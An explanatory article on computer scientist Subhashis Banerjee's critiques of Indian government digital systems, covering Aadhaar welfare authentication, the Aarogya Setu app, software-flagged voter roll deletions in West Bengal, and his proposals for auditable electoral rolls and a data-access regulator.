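# Subhashis Banerjee on accountability and regulation of AI in Indian government

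## Who Subhashis Banerjee is and what he asks of government computer systems

Subhashis Banerjee is an Indian computer scientist who works on computer vision and machine learning. Since 2016 he has also written papers, official submissions and newspaper articles about the computer systems the Indian state uses to identify, pay, list and monitor people. The largest of these is Aadhaar, the biometric identity number that over 1.3 billion people hold and that the state uses for welfare and many other services. Banerjee's main objection is that officials put such systems into service before anyone has worked out what they are for, how often they go wrong and how errors affect people. He rarely opposes the systems outright.

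### Career and writing

Banerjee completed his doctorate, on computational vision, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in 1989 and joined the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi the same year. He remained on its faculty until August 2023, spending part of that time on leave at Ashoka University, a private university in Haryana. He then moved to Ashoka, where he now heads the computer science department. Ashoka's *BIO-DATA* on him lists research ranging from reading mammograms to estimating living standards from satellite images. Some of his work is closely related to the things he criticises. He helped two IIT Delhi start-ups develop licence plate readers and cameras that catch speeding and red-light violations, which traffic departments in more than 20 cities have installed, and one of his doctoral students wrote a thesis on video surveillance.

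The earliest commentary listed on his IIT Delhi page, from January 2016, is about Free Basics, Facebook's offer of free access to a limited set of websites. That August he, Shweta Agrawal and Subodh Sharma completed an analysis of Aadhaar's privacy and security. For the next two years he wrote mainly about Aadhaar and the data protection law that India did not yet have. He proposed that the law include a regulator to control access to data in advance. From 2019 he wrote more about voting machines, the planned citizenship register and the linking of Aadhaar to voter rolls. In 2020 and 2021 he sat on the Citizens' Commission on Elections, an inquiry led by the retired Supreme Court judge Madan Lokur, and wrote about Covid apps and digital surveillance.

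Banerjee began writing about AI as a subject of its own fairly late. He published his first article on ChatGPT in February 2023 and a general discussion paper on digitalisation and AI a year later. Ashoka University's list of his work also includes two articles on AI and trust from the summer of 2025. In one of them, *When Machines Imagine* (2025), published in The India Forum, he argued that AI did not yet come with guarantees of correctness and therefore suited exploratory research and critically trained users better than public-facing services. In May 2026 he turned to universities in *AI is not killing education* (2026), arguing that AI exposes how much of what they measure and reward was never central to education.

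### The privacy ruling and the Aadhaar judgment

His early papers on Aadhaar came out while the Supreme Court of India was deciding what protection people in such databases had. In August 2017 nine judges held unanimously that the constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. The case grew out of a challenge to Aadhaar by K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, and the ruling is named after him. Any measure that restricts privacy must pass a test of proportionality. It must have a basis in law, suit a legitimate aim, and be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would serve the aim as well. The harm it does must also not outweigh the good.

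Five judges applied the test to Aadhaar in September 2018 and split four to one. The majority upheld the scheme for welfare payments and income tax, but struck down the provision that let private companies demand the number. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, dissenting, found the whole scheme unconstitutional. Banerjee writes in the discussion paper *Digitalisation, AI and Society* (2024) that the majority restricted Aadhaar to welfare, but this leaves out the tax ruling. He adds that Aadhaar is now used for voter lists, driving licences, property registration, vaccination records and much else, and that no law authorises several of its uses.

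Much of the proportionality test depends on engineering. A judge cannot tell whether a fingerprint check suits its aim without knowing how often the check fails, or whether it is necessary without knowing what a less intrusive design could do. Banerjee's demands are, in effect, a list of the facts a government would need to have ready before anyone could apply the test.

### What a system's builders should have to show

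The 2024 discussion paper is the fullest general statement of those demands. It begins with the principle that an agency that wants data on a whole population should be able to state what good it expects and how the data will bring that about. Banerjee calls the potential of digitalisation and AI for public good "unquestionable". Linked records, for example, might show how income, education and nutrition move together across the population, or give early warning of problems. He also credits the Unified Payments Interface, which carried over 12 billion transactions in January 2024, with empowering a vast section of working people. But he objects that arguments for such systems tend to stop at their potential, without explaining how it will be realised.

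*Whyfores and wherefores of the Centre for Digitisation, AI, and Society*, which Banerjee wrote with his colleague Debayan Gupta, explains why Ashoka University set up a research centre on these systems. Banerjee and Gupta mock the expectation that a "data-driven" state will "automagically" do much good and little harm. They object that in India "even corner cases may comprise millions", and that those millions are often the most marginalised. An error affecting one in a thousand Aadhaar holders would affect 1.3 million people.

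Banerjee then turns to use case analysis, which means working out in advance what a system is for, how it can fail and how each failure would affect people. He considers its absence the most problematic aspect of large public systems. For an identity check, the analysis starts with whether the check is sound, meaning it accepts nobody it should refuse, and complete, meaning it refuses nobody it should accept. No biometric check is perfectly sound or perfectly complete. The software scores how closely a finger matches the stored print, and somebody has to choose the minimum score that counts as a match. Raising that minimum keeps out more impostors but also turns away more rightful claimants. Banerjee therefore asks for the probability and consequences of each kind of error, since a refusal that would only delay an office worker at a door for a minute may leave a poor family without its grain.

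The probabilities cannot come from laboratory tests alone. *Standards for Articulating Digitalisation Benefits*, from the centre at Ashoka University, uses the example of subsidised food rations, where Aadhaar checks have in practice shut out some of the people entitled to them. It says that before ration shops are digitised, the government should establish how comfortable rural users are with fingerprint readers, what new costs each transaction brings, and how the check interacts with dealers and outdated equipment.

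Banerjee also asks these systems to protect privacy, which he thinks his own discipline has long confused with secrecy. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a record, but it doesn't stop a clerk with a valid password from passing on a patient's health record, or an agency from joining a citizen's tax, travel and medical files into one profile. The harms he lists include loss of control over one's own information, judgments based on data taken out of context, and function creep, the gradual spread of a system to uses nobody had agreed to. He argues that most of these harms come from a failure of purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for another. Enforcing that rule requires protection against insider attacks, which are misuse by people or programs with authorised access.

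Banerjee wants a threat model that states precisely who might misuse the system, how, and whom its users have to trust. His baseline is the privacy risk that would remain if the application ran with perfect security and did exactly what its specification requires. Some risk is unavoidable because the service itself has to reveal something to somebody. The designers can then be asked to justify any risk above that baseline and to name the people whose honesty the system depends on. He thinks most large public systems fail to win trust because nobody has spelled out which privacy problems their safeguards are supposed to solve.

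Agencies collect detailed, real-time data largely to run machine learning on it. Banerjee's remaining demand is for proof that the resulting predictions are reliable, reproducible and non-discriminatory. He cites theoretical results suggesting that fairness may be impossible to achieve unless the data has unusually favourable properties.

In the 2024 paper, Banerjee warns of systems that miss their purpose, shut people out and lose public trust. He does not frame the paper around accountability, but his demands are closely related to it. An audit is a check by someone outside the operating body that a system does what its operators say it does, and an auditor can do little if the operators have never stated a purpose or an error rate. Similarly, without a published failure rate, someone whom a machine wrongly turns away cannot show that her case is part of a pattern, and the official can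 blame her worn fingertips. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. Banerjee and Gupta come closest to this point when they write that opaque AI systems may leave citizens "feeling helpless to counter decisions".

Banerjee largely concedes that some of what he asks for depends on unfinished research. He lists as open problems how to specify use cases formally, how to remove bias from learning algorithms or even test for it, and how to keep voter rolls open to public checking without exposing the voters. *Taming the Elephant*, by Agrawal, Jhanwar, Banerjee and colleagues, offers a protocol for the voter roll problem. A government could fairly reply that it cannot wait for this research. That is a strong reply to a demand for formal guarantees, but a much weaker one to a demand for measured error rates, which a field trial can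 supply, or for a written statement of purpose, which needs no research.

### An early test: Aarogya Setu

Banerjee had applied most of these demands to a live system four years earlier. On 2 April 2020 the government launched Aarogya Setu, a Covid-19 contact-tracing app. Phones running the app detected one another by Bluetooth and recorded their location by GPS. When a user tested positive, the system assessed the people who had been nearby and alerted those at risk. The government's press office, PIB (2020), described a "privacy-first" design in which encrypted personal data stayed on the phone until medical workers needed it.

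Two weeks later Banerjee, Raman and Sharma (2020), in *Apps for COVID*, urged caution about all such apps and outlined a milder kind. It would be voluntary and would store contacts on the user's own phone as random tokens, and the user would decide whether to tell those contacts of a positive test. (Bhaskaran Raman teaches at IIT Bombay; Sharma was Banerjee's colleague in Delhi.) On 1 May, however, the Home Ministry made Aarogya Setu compulsory for large parts of the population, according to Save Our Privacy in *Kerala High Court hears challenges against mandatory imposition of Aarogya Setu*. The managing partner of a firm with 50 employees challenged the order in the Kerala High Court, and Banerjee supplied an expert affidavit.

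The affidavit became an article, *On the proportionality of Aarogya Setu* (Banerjee, Raman and Sharma, 2020). It begins with whether the app could work, since an intrusion that achieves nothing cannot be proportionate. The virus was thought to pass directly between people within about two metres. GPS is often unavailable indoors and can be wrong by tens of metres outdoors. Bluetooth signals pass through walls, which the virus does not, and weaken when a body is in the way, so a phone in a front pocket may miss an infected person close behind in a queue. Neither method is suited to tracing infection from a surface that someone touched hours before. Banerjee, Raman and Sharma insist that any measurement should come with an error model, but the government had published no rate of false alarms or missed cases.

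The paper then considers whether Aarogya Setu was necessary. Health workers in Kerala and in Dharavi, a crowded district of Mumbai, had contained outbreaks by tracing contacts by hand. Other countries' apps also collected less data. Most of them gave each phone a new random identifier at intervals, whereas Aarogya Setu appeared to fix one at registration, so a determined user might combine its signals with other information to identify an infected neighbour. Most of the other apps were also designed on the assumption that the central server might not be trustworthy. Aarogya Setu's users had to trust theirs completely, with no published access rules and no regulator. A false alarm could do real harm at a time when landlords were evicting doctors for fear of infection. The paper concludes that the app "does not appear to be proportionate".

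The government's case for Aarogya Setu rested on results. By 26 May 2020, 114 million people had downloaded the app, which had helped to identify about 500,000 Bluetooth contacts and more than 3,500 potential hotspots, according to IndBiz's *Aarogya Setu marks success in COVID-19 contact tracing* (2020). The government published the Android source code the same day. Pandey's *DG, NIC briefs at the press conference* records that it also offered researchers 100,000 rupees for finding security flaws. In August, the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Aarogya Setu introduces ‘Open API Service’* (2020) reported 6.6 million traced contacts and over 30,000 hotspots, each a square 300 metres across. Almost 27% of the contacts tested were positive.

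That last figure was higher than the share of all Indian tests then coming back positive, which was in single figures. The app's alerts were therefore clearly better than chance, and the authors' fear of officials on a "wild goose chase" looks overstated. But the ministry did not report how many of the 6.6 million took a test, or whether those who did already had symptoms. The positive rate among people the app flagged also does not show how many infected contacts it missed. Judging whether the app was necessary would require a comparison with contacts whom health workers found by hand, which the ministry did not give. The authors also gave no numbers for manual tracing, only two local successes.

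Later events mostly supported their concerns about data handling. In October 2020 The Quint reported, in *Govt fails to implement its own data protection safeguards*, that the government had set up neither the audits nor the anonymisation procedure that its own protocol for the app's data required. The Karnataka High Court, in a case that SFLC.in's *Anivar A Aravind v. Union of India [W.P No. 7483 of 2020]* summarises, took the preliminary view that the protocol was unlawful and barred the government from sharing users' health data under it without their informed consent. The judges relied on the 2017 privacy ruling and named purpose limitation as one of its essentials. One fear from April 2020 was that the tracking would outlast the emergency, but the government says it discontinued contact tracing and deleted the contact data with effect from 1 April 2021.

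## Identity checks and voter lists: who pays when an automated check is wrong

When an automated check wrongly refuses someone, that person loses a meal or a vote, while a wrong acceptance loses the state some grain or adds a false name to the voter list. Banerjee complains that officials have publicised the state's savings from using Aadhaar in welfare without measuring the losses to individuals.

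### The welfare test

In October 2017 Indian newspapers reported that an eleven-year-old girl had starved to death in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Her family had allegedly lost its subsidised grain because of a problem linking to Aadhaar. In *Aadhaar needs to pass a stringent welfare test*, Banerjee (2017) argued that Aadhaar needed to pass a welfare test even more than a privacy test. He gave no formula for the test, but its core requirements are that nobody who needs welfare should go without, whatever happened before Aadhaar, and that the government should publish the evidence.

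He wanted that evidence broken down by cause. Some families miss out because officials never put them on the list of the poor, which has nothing to do with Aadhaar. Others miss out because a clerk linked the wrong number, the network was down or the scanner rejected a fingerprint. A wrong link needs correcting only once, but a worn fingertip may fail every month. He also asked for biometric failure rates by age, gender, occupation and region. A hypothetical average failure rate of 2% could mean almost no failures among students and one in ten among elderly labourers.

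Banerjee also asked for a precise statement of how Aadhaar would reduce both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. He asked why the poor had to prove their identity at every purchase when better-off citizens did so only periodically. He conceded that most reports of exclusion were anecdotal and often did not establish the cause.

The same article outlined a check that needs neither a fingerprint nor a live connection. The ration card carries an encrypted, digitally signed photograph of the holder. The dealer's device reads the photograph and verifies the signature to confirm that nobody has altered it, and somebody compares the picture with the person at the counter. The device then takes a new photograph, timestamps it and stores it for upload when a network is available. Banerjee and Subodh Sharma argued for replacing fingerprint checks in *An offline alternative for Aadhaar-based biometric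 authentication*, which Ideas for India published in September 2018, two days before the Aadhaar judgment.

A failed fingerprint match stops the sale, but if the shop takes photographs instead, a doubtful sale can go ahead and an inspector can examine the pictures later. A dealer working with an impostor can then get the grain out of the shop before anyone looks, so the deterrent depends on somebody inspecting the photographs. Neither check stops a dealer from recording five kilos and handing over four. Banerjee wanted tamper-proof scales and records along the whole supply chain to address that.

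### Exclusion and savings

*Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look* (Banerjee, 2026) reports that only one study has directly evaluated Aadhaar's biometric authentication in welfare. The study covered the food subsidy in Jharkhand, which had about 33 million people at the last census. It found that corruption fell, but that between 1.5 and 2 million people lost access to their rations at some point during the rollout. Independent economists argued that this reading of the data was too favourable and that the reform had brought "pain without gain".

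The government credits Aadhaar-linked payments with saving hundreds of billions of rupees. The economist Reetika Khera traced one widely cited version of the figure and found that it was based on mistaking the total money transferred for the amount of fraud eliminated. Falling beneficiary numbers are also ambiguous, because the people removed can include both fake beneficiaries and real ones, such as a widow whose fingerprints no longer scan. Banerjee says no independent study has cleanly separated the two. Identity checks also miss theft further up the supply chain. He cites one estimate that about 44% of the grain never reached customers in 2007–08.

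The government and UIDAI, the agency that runs Aadhaar, responded to early reports of exclusion by denying them, citing savings and pointing out that the Aadhaar Act forbids refusing anyone their entitlement because of Aadhaar. The legal point is weak because the rule does not help a claimant when the dealer's machine will not release the grain. Defenders of biometric payments have better evidence from Andhra Pradesh, where a randomised trial covering about 19 million people found that biometric smartcards reduced payment delays and leakage. Banerjee accepts the result but points out that the smartcard programme began three years before Aadhaar and used a separate database. The trial is good evidence against rejecting fingerprints outright, but it did not test Aadhaar's design.

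Defenders also argue that Aadhaar stops anyone from enrolling twice, a claim that was important to the 2018 judgment. UIDAI says this check is 99.9% accurate. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found in 2022 that this figure was self-reported and that the process could still give one person several Aadhaar numbers. Banerjee adds that comparing 1.4 billion people with one another takes roughly 10¹⁸ comparisons, which he says no amount of hardware "simply erases". This overstates the computing problem, since 10,000 processors taking a microsecond per comparison would finish in about three years. The number of comparisons is a bigger problem for accuracy. Software that wrongly matched only one pair in a trillion would still produce about a million false matches, each of which could deny a genuine applicant an Aadhaar number.

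It is still unclear why links between Aadhaar and ration records fail. Ashoka University lists a project by Anustubh Agnihotri that uses official error records covering close to 20 million people to find out whether failures are associated with poverty and illiteracy or with weak local administration.

### Completeness before soundness

In early 2020 the government was preparing to update the National Population Register, a list of India's residents, and many people expected it to use the updated list to build a register of citizens. In *NPR and NRC* (2020), Banerjee and Om Damani, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, accepted that both registers, and the cleaning of voter lists, served legitimate aims. They asked whether officials could do the work correctly and what harm mistakes would cause.

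A citizenship register is complete if it includes every citizen and sound if it includes only citizens. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a list of everybody is complete and an empty list is sound. Banerjee and Damani argued that India's documents were too poor for a register to be both. The main proofs of citizenship would have to be people's birth certificates and evidence of where and when their parents were born. Even in 2016, only about 86% of births in India were registered, and only 60% in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. Officials also had no foolproof way to tell genuine documents from forgeries. Aadhaar could not make up for the missing documents, since a 2019 survey had found that 30% of homeless people did not have it.

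The home minister had promised that nobody would have to show documents or be marked doubtful, which Banerjee and Damani thought would make the register unsound and of little use. But rules from 2003 let a local registrar mark people as doubtful without any specified test, which would make the register incomplete. They considered incompleteness worse because it can disenfranchise people and force the old, the sick and migrant workers to pay bribes or buy forged papers, while an unsound process wastes time and money. They therefore favoured putting completeness first and accepting "a few more millions" as Indians, while tightening the borders.

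Their ranking of soundness and completeness largely determines who carries the burden of proof, though they did not use that term. Some people will have papers that don't show whether they belong on the list. If soundness comes first, officials leave such a person off until she proves her claim, whereas if completeness comes first, she stays on until the state proves that she does not belong. A country with patchy records has many such people, so the rule for doubtful cases may matter more than the quality of the matching software.

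Indian election law already had a rule like this. Gupta (2026), in *India’s SIR Voter Purge Shows Digital Authoritarianism in Action*, writes that in 1992 the Election Commission told its officers that voters had to prove their citizenship. More than 16,000 residents of one Delhi slum lost their votes. The Supreme Court stopped the exercise in 1995, holding that officials should presume a name already on the roll had been added by proper procedure.

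### The voter list revision of 2025–26

In June 2025 the Election Commission began a Special Intensive Revision of India's voter lists, first in Bihar and then in 12 more states and territories. By October 2026 it had left more than 130 million names off draft rolls, according to Gupta. That total would include people who had died or moved. Banerjee does not appear to have commented on the revision, and his August 2026 article on Aadhaar does not mention it. Any judgment of the revision based on the argument he made with Damani therefore extends that argument and is not his stated view.

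After Bihar, the Commission let voters stay on the roll without documents if they could link themselves or a relative to a list from about 2002. The Reporters’ Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, quotes the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, as saying that the burden of proof was moving "from the citizens to the database". Had it worked like that, the revision would have been close to what Banerjee and Damani wanted. But weeks before the draft lists were due, the Commission switched on software that searched these links for "logical discrepancies". It flagged a voter if:

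- more than six people had linked themselves to the same ancestor;
- a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter;
- a grandparent was less than 40 years older;
- the relative's name did not match the old roll; or
- the voter's gender did not fit the name.

None of these shows that a person is ineligible. A grandfather with seven adult grandchildren would trigger the first. In West Bengal the software also had to turn old Bengali records into English, and it rendered the tribal surname Xalxo as "Khalkho", according to The Reporters' Collective. It could also flag a man who had shortened Mohammed to Md. A senior official admitted that he did not know whether the digitised rolls were 95% or 60% accurate. In November 2025 the Commission had told the Supreme Court that an older program for finding duplicate voters gave results of "variable" accuracy, The Reporters' Collective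 found.

In Madhya Pradesh the software initially flagged 23.5 million people, 41% of the state's voters. West Bengal, which is better documented, had 76.6 million voters before the revision, according to Article 14's *In West Bengal, Errors, Opacity & A Skew Against Muslim Voters*. Shortly before the state election in April, 2.7 million people still could not vote, according to Dasgupta (2026) in *Why Election Commission Leaving 27 Lakh Voters in Limbo is a Threat*.

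| Date | West Bengal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 13.1 million voters flagged for discrepancies | The Reporters’ Collective |
| 16 December 2025 | 70.8 million names on the draft roll | Article 14 |
| 2 January 2026 | 9.5 million voters still flagged | The Reporters’ Collective |
| 24 January 2026 | Over 15 million summonses prepared, 9.5 million delivered, 3 million people heard | The Reporters’ Collective |
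| February 2026 | 70.46 million names on the final roll | Article 14 |
| April 2026 | 2.7 million people left without a vote | Dasgupta |

These figures are hard to reconcile. The Commission never explained how it had cleared 3.6 million flags by 2 January. Summonses also went to some of the 3.2 million people whom the software could not link to the old roll, but even counting all of them, the total falls short of 15 million.

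A flagged voter was handed a printed notice and had to attend a hearing with documents or send a representative. Two registration officers told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. Four people sharing 4,000 notices over eight hours would have about half a minute for each. District officials asked for written guidance on how to resolve a discrepancy but had received none by early January.

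In its defence, the Commission told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that officers signed them after applying their minds to each case. A senior state election official was less sure, and called it "a question of degree". Banerjee and Damani's argument suggests a different objection, which would hold even if the officers had read every notice carefully. The Commission was asking people already on the roll to prove their right to be there because a program had found an oddity in 20-year-old data.

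An invented example shows how such a program can look accurate even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a state has 70 million listed voters, of whom 1% are ineligible, and the software flags 90% of the ineligible and only 5% of the eligible. It flags 630,000 people correctly and 3,465,000 wrongly, so about 85% of its flags are wrong. For even half of them to be right, it could flag no more than about 0.9% of eligible voters. Now suppose that one in ten of the wrongly flagged miss their hearing, perhaps because they are working in another state. If officials remove everyone who fails to appear, 346,500 eligible people lose their votes, which they would keep if officials needed evidence before removing anyone.

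The Commission has published no error rates for West Bengal, but the outcome allows a rough estimate. Even if all 2.7 million people without a vote in April were ineligible, they would be only about a fifth of the 13.1 million whom the software first flagged. The true share could be somewhat higher, because some flagged voters left the roll at other stages. Still, the Commission seems to have kept most of the people originally flagged.

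The flags were also concentrated in Muslim-majority districts such as Malda and Murshidabad. Initially, there were relatively few people in these districts whom the software failed to link to the old roll, and shortened Muslim names are among those it handles badly. Both facts weaken the argument that more people were flagged there because the districts border Bangladesh and are likely to have more illegal migrants.

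In January 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the Commission to publish the previously withheld names of flagged voters, so people could at least find out that they were under suspicion. But the court declined to halt the revision, and in May it upheld the Bihar exercise. In October the judges said that they had allowed the discrepancy category in West Bengal only as an interim measure and had not ruled on its legality (Roy, *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR*). By then the state had voted and changed its government. The Commission denies that the deletions caused Trinamool, the losing party, to lose 31 seats, and adds that Trinamool won 21 seats by margins smaller than the number of deletions (Jain 2026, *Wrong To Say SIR Adjudicated Deletions Led To Trinamool Loss*).

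Hindustan Times' *81% pleas before Bengal post-SIR tribunals seek cuts, not inclusion* (2026) reports that about 700,000 people appealed against their exclusion, though most of the cases before the tribunals were requests to remove more names. Kapil Sibal, a senior lawyer and critic of the revision, writes in *The missing votes and the politics of electoral deletion* (2026) that tribunals restored "the overwhelming majority" of challenged names. People with good documents are the most likely to appeal, so this is weaker evidence about those who did not.

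Some names on the voter lists probably should be deleted. In Bihar, where the Commission did not use its duplicate-detection software, The Reporters' Collective found 1.4 million suspected duplicates on the final list. Banerjee and Damani's claim that unsound registers mainly waste resources is weakest for voter lists, because false names can change the result in a close seat. The journalists proposed that software suggest cases and officials verify them on the ground before deleting anyone, which is compatible with putting completeness first. The Commission could also have estimated the share of wrong flags to within about three percentage points by visiting a random sample of 1,000 flagged voters.

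### A voter list that outsiders can check

Outsiders usually check a voter list by reading it. In December 2026 a teenager-led group released digitised Indian rolls as open data that anyone could check, according to Hindustan Times' *Teenager-led group releases digitised electoral roll data amid SIR row* (2026). But published rolls also let parties guess voters' religion from their names and their income from their addresses, and then target them. *Publicly auditable privacy-preserving electoral rolls* (Agrawal, Jhanwar and colleagues, 2024), which Banerjee co-wrote, proposes a way to check a list without publishing it.

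A voter registers with a national identity number, proof of eligibility and a live photograph, and receives a separate voting number. The system encrypts the details and posts them on a public board. Several servers then shuffle and re-encrypt the entries in turn, so that nobody can connect a voting number with a national identity number unless all the servers collude. A local officer sees the details for his area and approves or rejects each entry. At the polling booth, another officer compares the voter with the registered photograph and takes a new one.

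Every voter leaves with a receipt, even if an officer turns her away. If the officer rejects her for using someone else's number, the receipt shows that number and her photograph, which an auditor can compare with the identity records. If the officer says she has already registered, he must print the photograph from the earlier registration. An acceptance slip tears into four parts, and the voter gives the auditor one of three permitted pairs, chosen at random. This lets the auditor test whether the officer encrypted her details correctly without seeing her whole identity. A false slip fails the test for at least one of the three pairs, so each check has at least a one-in-three chance of exposing it.

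Auditors and political parties can also open a random sample of entries. They check that each belongs to a real, eligible person, visiting the address if necessary, and that the photograph from the polling booth shows the same face. This works even if every official and server is corrupt. Each fake vote leaves its own bad entry, so the sample can be small. If 1% of entries were false, a sample of 500 would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all, however long the roll.

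The full list of names and addresses stays hidden. Officers also hide who voted by posting dummy votes for people who did not vote. The national identity numbers are visible so that anyone can look for duplicates. The privacy guarantee is weaker than the guarantee against fraud, because it holds only if at least one server is honest and the officers do not leak what they see.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that two photographs of the same person always match and that photographs of different people never do, which excludes identical twins. They also assume that nobody can fake a live photograph certified by trusted hardware or rival observers, and that eligibility does not depend on which photograph an official uses. Finally, they assume that nobody has two national identity numbers and that the numbers never change.

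Some of these assumptions are hard to reconcile with Banerjee's other work. The first two require a perfectly complete and perfectly sound face matcher, but he says no biometric check meets that standard. The paper lists India among the countries that already have an identity system to prevent duplicates, yet he argued in 2020 and again in 2026 that nobody outside UIDAI had verified that the system does so. A person with two Aadhaar numbers could register twice, and both entries would pass the protocol's audit. The protocol also assumes that official documents can publicly show who is eligible, but Banerjee and Damani had argued that they often cannot do this for citizenship in India.

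## Data protection law: his design for a regulator that controls access in advance

The electoral roll protocol protects a single list, but Banerjee had made a much broader proposal in January 2018. India was then preparing its first data protection law, and a committee led by the retired Supreme Court judge B. N. Srikrishna was collecting comments. Banerjee wanted an independent regulator to approve every program that reads a large personal database, and then to authorise each use of the data as it happens. An official without authorisation could not open a record.

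### Why he doubts consent and penalties

Banerjee (2018), in *Authorisation and access control architecture as a framework for data and privacy*, accepts that the state may collect data but wants a guarantee that officials can use it only for legitimate purposes approved beforehand. He argues that the usual safeguards cannot provide this. Consent means little where the law compels people to hand over data, as it does for income tax. Where taking part is voluntary, people face long notices and few alternatives, so they click "I Agree" without reading. European law offers some people an explanation of automated decisions, but those who don't know that a decision about them was wrong will not ask for one. He also expects most explanations to be "inane" unless experts have audited the algorithm and its data.

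Penalties depend on somebody noticing the violation. Banerjee's example is a person who loses her job, perhaps because someone accessed her medical data without authorisation. Her employer gives a different reason, and she may never find out which was the real one.

Misuse by insiders is especially hard to catch, because they are supposed to have access. Two years later, Banerjee and four co-authors developed his proposal into a fuller design in *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (Agrawal, Singh and colleagues, 2020). They call insider attacks the biggest threat to privacy in public databases, and add that the insider may be working for influential people in the government and may be able to read the logs and audit trails too.

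The argument for prevention is strongest for misuse that goes unnoticed. When a database turns up online, the failure is obvious, and fines may deter that sort of carelessness. Banerjee accepts this and wants prevention in addition to the usual remedies.

### How the design works

In the 2020 design, the agency that runs a database keeps the machines and the encrypted data but cannot read the data, because an independent regulator controls the keys. The regulator has no physical access to the data.

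Agency staff never query the database directly. Instead, the agency writes programs, which Agrawal and colleagues call trusted executables, each with declared inputs and outputs. Before a program is used, the regulator examines whether the processing is legal, how much it reveals about people and, if it uses AI, whether it is likely to discriminate. People do most of this work, because Agrawal and colleagues think software alone cannot determine the privacy and fairness effects of AI. Approved programs are public, and any change needs fresh approval.

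The paper's running example is a hospital. Suppose a doctor wants to see a patient's MRI scan:

1. The patient, who has consulted the doctor, signs a digital consent under a virtual identity, which is a pseudonym she uses only with this hospital.
2. The program on the doctor's terminal asks the regulator's server for access and specifies the type of data it expects.
3. The server checks that the program is the approved version and confirms with a separate identity authority that both people are who they claim to be. It then applies the rule for this type of data, which might be that only a doctor whom the patient has consulted may see it.
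4. If everything matches, the server sends a decryption key to the program. Neither the doctor nor the hospital receives it.
5. The program decrypts the scan and displays it.

The patient has agreed only to consult the doctor. The regulator's rules then determine what the doctor may see, so the patient does not have to work through a privacy policy.

The machine also enforces purpose limitation, because the data is readable only inside approved programs, which can release only their declared outputs. A hospital clerk cannot export the scans to an insurer, because no approved program does that. An analyst studying the same patients would use a different program, which releases only an age band, sex and diagnosis.

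Every access goes through the regulator's server, which can record the program, the type of data, the person asking and the consent or approval relied on. The 2018 submission called for both the regulator and the agency to keep such logs, in a form that neither could later disown. It also called for the system to tell people automatically about each use of their data and its outcome, which would make both much easier to contest.

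The design combines several existing techniques, and each has to work for the whole to hold.

| Technique | Role in the design | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware, such as Intel's SGX | Runs a program in a sealed area of the processor and sends the regulator a signed fingerprint of its code | The seal must hold even against the agency that owns the machine |
| Encryption by data type | Locks each item under a label such as "MRI image" | The regulator must guard the keys and release them only to authorised programs |
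| Anonymous credentials | Let people prove facts about themselves under separate pseudonyms | The identity authority must issue them properly, and no name, address or network trace may link them |
| Encrypted displays | Carry data to the screen | Other software on the user's computer must not be able to intercept it |
| Manual review | Decides which programs may run | Reviewers must recognise a harmful program |

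None of this stops a doctor from photographing the screen. Agrawal and colleagues reply that such copying is slow and unsuited to large automated attacks. That is a good answer to concerns about mass profiling, but it does not protect a patient whose former husband works at the hospital and needs only her record.

### A welfare payment from request to result

The paper also applies the design to Direct Benefit Transfer, the Indian government's system for paying subsidies into bank accounts. As the paper describes the system, a ministry official prepares a file of Aadhaar numbers, schemes and amounts and sends it to a central platform. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) looks up the bank for each Aadhaar number, and the bank looks up the account. Because the same number appears at every stage, anyone who obtains the file can match it with other databases. Agrawal and colleagues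 cite reports that the bank and address details of millions of recipients had leaked, and that in some cases criminals had redirected the payments.

In their version, a recipient has one pseudonym for welfare and another for her bank. When she enrols, she gives NPCI an encrypted record that links the two and names the bank. A welfare official later requests a payment to her welfare pseudonym. NPCI's approved program obtains the key from a financial regulator, reads the link inside the sealed hardware and forwards the payment under her bank pseudonym to her bank, which credits her account. The official does not learn where she banks, nobody at NPCI sees the link, and the pseudonyms in a leaked payment file are of little use elsewhere.

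However, someone has to create those pseudonyms, and the paper relies on "simple and intuitive interfaces" that it does not describe, for people who may never have used a computer. It also provides no way to trace a payment that goes to the wrong account. In his 2017 article on welfare, Banerjee worried about clerks linking the wrong Aadhaar number. Fewer people could see such a mistake under this design, so the regulator would need to approve a program for finding and correcting it.

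### The bills and the 2023 Act

The Srikrishna committee reported in July 2018 and proposed a draft bill. Banerjee (2018), in *Comments on the draft data protection bill*, welcomed the committee's plans for an independent Data Protection Authority, for regulating the government as well as companies, and for a new law on intelligence gathering. But he objected to having UIDAI both hold and regulate Aadhaar data, and to relying on consent in a country with low digital literacy. He thought phrases such as "fair and reasonable" processing gave a regulator little to act on. He also thought the committee said too little about digital identity, the safe use of AI and insider attacks.

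The bill that the government introduced in 2019 gave the regulator less power than the 2018 draft had. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, pointed out that the central government, instead of the regulator, would decide which further kinds of data counted as sensitive. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022 and published a new draft that November, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Legislative Brief*.

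In *Gaps in data protection*, Banerjee (2023) criticised the November draft just after the cabinet had approved a bill for parliament. He argued that the privacy ruling required a law before the state could intrude, but the draft allowed any purpose that no law expressly forbade. It set no standard for judging whether a system was legitimate or proportionate. It relied on complaints and penalties after harm had occurred, and its category of "deemed consent" gave the state too much power. It also failed to address bias in AI.

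*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023), which Parliament passed in August 2023, meets some of his objections. It drops the term "deemed consent" and the general public-interest ground he disliked. Consent now covers only the data that the stated purpose requires. If a user agrees to give a telemedicine app her contact list, that part of her consent does not count. Anyone likely to use personal data to make a decision about someone must also ensure that the data is accurate and consistent. That duty applies only to the data, though, and a program can still reach a bad decision from accurate data.

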